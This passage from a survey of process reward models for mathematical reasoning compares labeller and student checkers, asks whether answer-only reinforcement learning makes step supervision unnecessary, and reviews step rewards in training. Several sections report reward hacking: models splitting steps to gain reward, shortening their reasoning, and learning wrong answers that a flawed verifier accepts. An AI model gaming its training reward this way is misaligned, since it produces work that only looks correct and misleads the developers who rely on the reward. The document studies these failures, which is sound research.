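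On mathematics benchmarks, filtering has not prevented good results on hard problems. GenPRM-7B scored 69.8 on Omni-MATH with one verdict per step, although it had trained only on problems from MATH. But losing the hard cases probably makes PRMs worse than they could be. Duan and colleagues trained ActPRM further on 256,000 solutions that it had been unsure about, and it did better than when trained on the same number chosen at random. Their method selects the difficult cases that consensus filtering tends to remove, and relies on one strong labeller to judge them. Its own weakness is that it never sends the labeller solutions that the PRM is confidently wrong about.

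Another option is to correct doubtful labels instead of discarding the solutions. Xie and colleagues replaced labels that strongly contradicted their PRM's own scores. This keeps more of the hard cases, but the PRM could overwrite a correct label.

### Whether a student can surpass its labeller

The table compares ProcessBench scores for the student PRMs and the models that labelled their training data. The score for QwQ-32B comes from Duan and colleagues, who call it an empirical upper bound for PRMs trained on that model's labels. Feng and colleagues reported 83.7 for the same model.

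| Student | Labeller | Training solutions | Labeller's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with Monte Carlo labels | Not published | 61.2 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with Monte Carlo labels | Not published | 61.2 | 78.3 |
| ActPRM (7B) | QwQ-32B | 563,030, after the first trial | 81.6 | 75.0 |
| GenPRM-7B | QwQ-32B, with relative progress | 23,000 | 81.6 | 75.2 (80.5 with eight votes) |
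| GenPRM-32B | QwQ-32B, with relative progress | 23,000 | 81.6 | 77.6 (82.6 with eight votes) |

Both Qwen PRMs scored clearly higher than their labeller, so a labeller's score isn't an upper limit for PRMs trained on its labels. The Qwen models had the advantage of starting from models specialised in mathematics, and their Monte Carlo labels added information from known answers that the labeller didn't have.

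No model trained on QwQ-32B's verdicts has clearly surpassed it. GenPRM-32B came closest, but it needed eight votes to reach a similar score. ActPRM scored more than six points below QwQ-32B, though it has less than a quarter as many parameters and scores steps without writing anything first. A small model that nearly matches the one that labelled its training data can still be useful if it needs much less compute to run.

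Rahman and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can learn from its own repeated checks. They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to write the solutions, label them by majority vote over repeated checks, and serve as the starting model for the PRM. The trained PRM scored 65.1, compared with 61.2 for the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a prompted judge. When each label came from a single check, the PRM scored 61.8, so voting added 3.3 points.

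The highest score for a trained checker comes from a method that uses no judge's verdicts. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model writes a chain of thought, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is correct. Its reward depends only on that prediction. After training on 3,200 solutions, it scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, above prompted GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude 4.7 Opus but below o1-mini's 87.9. The starting model had already been trained to reason, so some of its skill probably came from that earlier training. But the result shows that a small checker can score higher than QwQ-32B without training on a larger model's verdicts.

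## Whether process supervision is still needed

In May 2025, Feng and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning on final answers alone teaches a model to check steps as well as solve problems, so PRMs may not be essential for complex reasoning. In their comparison, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on ProcessBench than every PRM. They also supported the argument with a training run, a test of whether models judge better on problems they can solve, and experiments in choosing among solutions.

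### Learning to check from answer rewards

The training run started from Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions. For each problem in a public set of about 17,000, the model wrote 16 solutions, and training rewarded the ones with the right final answer. As the model got more problems right, its ProcessBench F1 rose on all four problem sets. On GSM8K and MATH, F1 rose sharply within the first 80 training steps, while accuracy improved more gradually. The gains on Omni-MATH were modest.

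The early rise in F1 may come from better formatting rather than better error detection. A reply on ProcessBench counts only if a program can extract an index from it, and a base model often fails to give its answer in the required form. Training that rewards properly presented answers could fix this before the model gets any better at finding errors. Measuring the share of replies with an extractable index at each stage of training would help to separate the two explanations.

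In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) got mixed results from instruction-tuned models. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on the same problems, then had them judge whether solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B were correct. The table gives the percentage of right verdicts.

| Starting model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
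|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training to solve problems improved judgement only in the largest model and worsened it in the middle-sized one. The models in the last column judged their own solutions during training and were rewarded when the verdict agreed with the answer key. They became about as good at solving problems as the models trained to solve them. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 38.4% over six test sets, against 38.9% for its counterpart trained to solve problems, and used about a quarter as many tokens. Judging a solution often involves working out the problem, which may be why the training carried over. These verdicts concern whole solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how the training affects a model's ability to locate errors.

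*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that models that scored higher at solving tended to be better judges when they saw only the final answer (a correlation of 0.63), but worse ones when they saw the full chain of thought (−0.53). Differences between the tasks and training methods could have produced these correlations.

### Judging problems that the model can't solve

Feng and colleagues also had four models solve the ProcessBench problems and compared the results with the models' judgements. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts for all 3,400 cases.

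| Model | Cases where it solved the problem | Judged rightly when solved (%) | Judged rightly when not solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,012 | 72.9 | 30.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2,512 | 77.7 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2,612 | 81.9 | 69.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 2,662 | 83.2 | 71.8 |

QwQ-32B correctly judged 72% of the solutions to problems it had got wrong itself. This is encouraging for using models to check work beyond their own ability, and it fits the Hard2Verify results, where GPT-5 was better at judging solutions than at writing correct ones. But some of the problems QwQ-32B got wrong were probably not beyond its ability, since a model that fails a problem once might solve it on another attempt.

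The paper relies on a chi-square test, which found a statistically significant link between solving and judging for every model. The test's p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if solving and judging were unrelated. It doesn't measure the size of the gap. With 3,400 cases, p is close to 0 for both Qwen2.5-32B, whose gap is 42 percentage points, and QwQ-32B, whose gap is 11. If QwQ-32B had produced the same percentages on 200 cases, p would have been about 0.09. The phi coefficient, which is 0 for no link and 1 for a perfect one, measures the link's strength. It is 0.42 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.12 for QwQ-32B.

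A link between solving problems and judging solutions doesn't show that learning to solve problems makes a model a better judge. Difficulty could also produce the link, because solutions to hard problems are harder to check. Comparing cases within one problem set removes part of this effect, but a gap remains. On OlympiadBench, QwQ-32B judged 82% of cases correctly when it had solved the problem and 76% when it hadn't. On Omni-MATH, the figures were 78% and 66%.

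Also, the counts may come from a separate experiment in which the judge had its own solution in the prompt. They match that experiment's accuracies for every model except R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. If so, Qwen2.5-32B scored 31% partly because it trusted its own wrong solutions, and the table overstates how much the model's judgement depends on its ability to solve the problem.

The separate experiment tested whether a model judges better with its own solution as a reference:

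| Judge | ProcessBench F1 without its own solution | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45.1 | 63.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 76.7 | 79.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.7 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.5 | 81.1 |

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gained 18.8 points with a reference, though the paper elsewhere gives its score without one as 49.3, which would make the gain 14.6. It gained most on GSM8K, where its F1 rose by 23 points and it solved the problem in 95% of cases. Its F1 rose by less than 2 points on Omni-MATH, where it solved the problem in 40% of cases.

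Feng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models gained nothing because reinforcement learning had already taught them to judge reasoning. A simpler explanation is that a reasoning model works through much of the problem while it checks, so its own earlier solution adds little and can mislead it if that solution is wrong.

### Whether the models learned by reinforcement learning alone

Feng and colleagues describe QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 as models trained only by reinforcement learning, but both had other training. Qwen's model card, *QwQ-32B*, lists both supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and reinforcement learning. Alibaba (2025) adds that some of the rewards came from a general reward model. Neither source describes the contents of the fine-tuning examples.

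According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning for fine-tuning, then ran reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. It then fine-tuned the model again, on about 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). The last stage was 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning, with reward models for helpfulness and safety used only in the final 400.

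None of these stages rewarded individual steps, so DeepSeek-R1 is still evidence that a good checker doesn't need step rewards, but it can't show that reinforcement learning alone was enough. DeepSeek-R1-Zero would be a better test of that, because DeepSeek trained this earlier model only by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but Feng and colleagues didn't report ProcessBench scores for it or its base model.

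### Using a checker to choose answers

A model that finds errors well may still be of little help in choosing answers. Feng and colleagues had QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 write 64 solutions to each of 78 problems, 60 from AIME 2024 and 2025 and 18 from a Chinese competition. They then compared ways of picking one. The paper's percentages correspond to these numbers of solved problems:

| Method | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
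|---|---|---|
| A single solution | 56 | 57 |
| Most common answer of 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Chosen by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64 | 64 |
| Chosen by the model that wrote them | 66 | 66 |
| At least one of the 64 was right | 73 | 72 |

The PRM did no better than a majority vote. With fewer solutions to choose from, it was sometimes slightly ahead and sometimes slightly behind. Each model did a little better when it chose among its own solutions, but the gain was only two problems out of 78, which could easily be chance. Between them, the two models had written a right answer to 17 problems that the majority vote got wrong, and letting them choose recovered only four of these.

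On hard problems, the models approved far too many of their own solutions. QwQ-32B approved 55 of its 64 solutions to one problem from the Chinese competition, but only two of those 55 had the right answer. Three of all 64 were right, so a solution picked at random was slightly more likely to be right than an approved one. DeepSeek-R1 approved 39 of its 64 solutions to the same problem, and ten of those were right, also a slightly lower share than among all 64.

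On the 12 hard problems that the paper lists for QwQ-32B, the model approved 6 of its 18 right solutions and 168 of its 750 wrong ones. When right solutions are this rare, even a good judge would approve mostly wrong ones. If a judge approved 90% of right solutions and rejected 90% of wrong ones, and three of 64 solutions were right, only about 31% of those it approved would be right. QwQ-32B judged much less accurately than that. Some of the right solutions it rejected may have contained a wrong step.

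Trained checkers look more useful when the model writing the solutions is weaker. Khalifa and colleagues used ThinkPRM, their generative PRM, to guide Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct through 100 MATH problems by keeping the most promising partial solutions at each stage. The 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM gave results about 5 points better than a discriminative PRM built from the same model, and averaging four checks of each partial solution added about 5 more. ThinkPRM also beat an untrained judge of the same size.

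In best-of-N, the team had each checker score complete solutions and chose the answer whose solutions had the highest total score. The 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM matched or beat the discriminative PRM on the MATH problems. It led by 8 points on 86 physics questions and by 4.5 points on 200 programming problems, though it had been trained to check only mathematics.

ThinkPRM did less well in a later comparison with stronger models. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem. Four models from different developers, including Qwen3-235B, then each solved the problem once without seeing those solutions. Their most common answer was used to pick one of the 12. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each method picked a correct answer. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

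| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of the 12 answers | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| One model scoring its own solutions | 93.2 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 26.3 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 93.6 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| Agreement among four models | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| Best possible choice | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

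Liu attributes the result to the models making different mistakes, so that their votes for wrong answers are spread out while their votes for the right one add up. The panel also added three more models that could solve the problems. When it answered AIME 2024 directly, it got 70.0% right, more than a perfect choice among Qwen3-235B's solutions would have achieved. The comparison is therefore partly between checking a solution and asking stronger models to solve the problem.

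The method also fails when the models all give the same wrong answer, as all four did on 3% of the GPQA questions. It doesn't examine steps, and it only works on problems with short answers that a program can compare. Still, its results are good evidence that a developer with access to several strong models doesn't need a PRM to choose answers to such problems.

### Step verdicts as training rewards

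Early in its work on R1, DeepSeek tried using a PRM in training and gave up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the company's reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Models also learn to exploit a PRM's scores (reward hacking), and repeatedly retraining the PRM to prevent this complicates the process. Checkers of mathematical steps have improved much since then, but reward hacking remains a problem.

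Step rewards are appealing because a wrong final answer doesn't show where a solution went wrong. In *InT* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro located the first error in failed solutions, and more than 60% of these errors came after the 50th step. Training that penalises every step of a failed solution equally discourages the sound steps along with the bad one.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, dealt with this by using a PRM only to find the first error. They compared their method, VPPO, with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several solutions to a problem and training favours those with above-average rewards. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. VPPO also gave 0.5 to the text before the first error in a wrong solution.

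Suppose a model writes four solutions, one right and three wrong, and VPPO gives a reward of 0.5 to the first half of one wrong solution and 0 to the second half. That solution's average reward is 0.25, so the group's average is (1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.31. The first half is 0.19 above the group's average, so training makes it more likely, while the second half is 0.31 below and becomes less likely. With answer rewards alone, both halves would have become less likely.

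The team located the errors with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, using a threshold they had tuned on ProcessBench. The table gives average accuracy on eight sets of mathematics problems. For the third column, the training reward was the answer reward plus the average of a PRM's step scores.

| Starting model | Answer reward only | Plus average step score | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
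| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking mode | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

VPPO was 1.4 to 1.9 points better than answer rewards alone, while average step scores made all three models worse. VPPO's gains are modest, but it needed only about 10% more time per training step. The gains are some of the best evidence that locating the first error can help in training.

A preliminary test in the same paper is less convincing. On eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the model failed all 32 attempts from scratch but succeeded at least once when it continued from the sound part of a failed solution. However, it had 32 attempts from each of these starting points, or up to 1,024 per problem, so some of the successes may just reflect the extra attempts.

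The model also learned to exploit an early version of the reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues identified steps by labels such as "Step 3" and gave the extra reward only to text before the first wrong step. If a step contained three correct calculations and a wrong one, the model could get more reward by splitting it into four steps, because the three correct ones would then count. As a result, its solutions filled up with tiny steps. The team reduced the splitting by not rewarding a stretch of text just before the error.

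In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), several kinds of step reward made the models' responses much shorter, and the models stopped reconsidering their work. A model trained with a reward based on the logarithm of each step's score avoided this and reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, while one trained with the same score without the logarithm reached 13.3%.

The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues describes another remedy, called PURE, which bases the reward on the lowest step score instead of the sum. If step scores are summed, a solution with ten trivial steps that each score 0.9 gets twice the reward of one with five useful steps that score the same. PURE gives both solutions a reward of 0.9, so adding trivial steps doesn't increase the reward.

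In *ConsensusBench*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) score steps without a learned model. They collect several correct solutions to each problem and extract the intermediate results that the solutions share. If the problem is to count the integers from 1 to 100 divisible by 4 or by 6, these results could be the number of multiples of 4 (25), of 6 (16) and of both (8). A program then checks how many of these results appear in a new solution, so a solution that gets only the last count wrong would get two thirds of the credit instead of none. The paper reports better results than with answer rewards alone. However, the method works only on problems that models can already solve, because it needs at least three correct solutions to each. The program also can't check whether the reasoning behind the intermediate results is sound.

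### Flawed solutions with right answers, and proofs

VPPO doesn't change the reward for a solution with the right answer, even if one of its steps is wrong. The argument for process supervision is strongest for these solutions. In *Right Is Not Enough*, about half of the right answers had unsound reasoning. The answers came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, the two models at the centre of Feng and colleagues' argument, and a reward based on the answer would have been the same whether or not the reasoning was sound.

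The study doesn't show that answer rewards caused the flaws, because it included no comparable models trained with step rewards. A 2022 comparison by Uesato and colleagues suggests that they did, but it used a much weaker model and much easier problems.

One way to penalise such flaws is to have a general model check every solution during training. *CAPO* (2025) prompts an off-the-shelf model several times to list the wrong steps in each solution, combines the lists by a vote, and penalises the text of the steps left after the vote. The method trains no PRM, but it is still process supervision. If answer rewards alone can produce a good judge, as Feng and colleagues argue, that judge can supply the step verdicts for training other models. QwQ-32B already did this when it labelled the training data for ActPRM and GenPRM. On this view, reasoning models reduce the need for PRMs trained on human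 labels but make process supervision easier to provide.

Proofs have no final answer to reward, which is a reason to judge the reasoning directly. DeepSeek, which had dropped learned rewards for reasoning in R1, returned to them in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). The team trained one model, the verifier, to find problems in proofs and used its judgements to train another model to write proofs. A further check, called meta-verification, examined whether the reported problems were real. As the proofs became harder to judge, the team used more compute to check them and turned the results into new training labels for the verifier, without human annotators. The verifier judges the whole argument, so this isn't the step-by-step scoring that DeepSeek had rejected, but the reward does depend on the reasoning.

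A verifier's average accuracy may not show how well it will work for training models. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models with verifiers built to make mistakes. When a verifier accepted wrong numbers close to the right answer, the models learned to produce such numbers, until the verifier accepted nearly all their wrong answers. Accepting errors on only one side of the right answer did more harm than accepting them on both sides, apparently because it taught the models to consistently guess too high or too low.

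A proof verifier that tends to overlook missing cases would have a comparable weakness. The PRMBench results suggest that many checkers have this weakness, and a model trained against such a verifier could learn to leave out the cases it can't prove.
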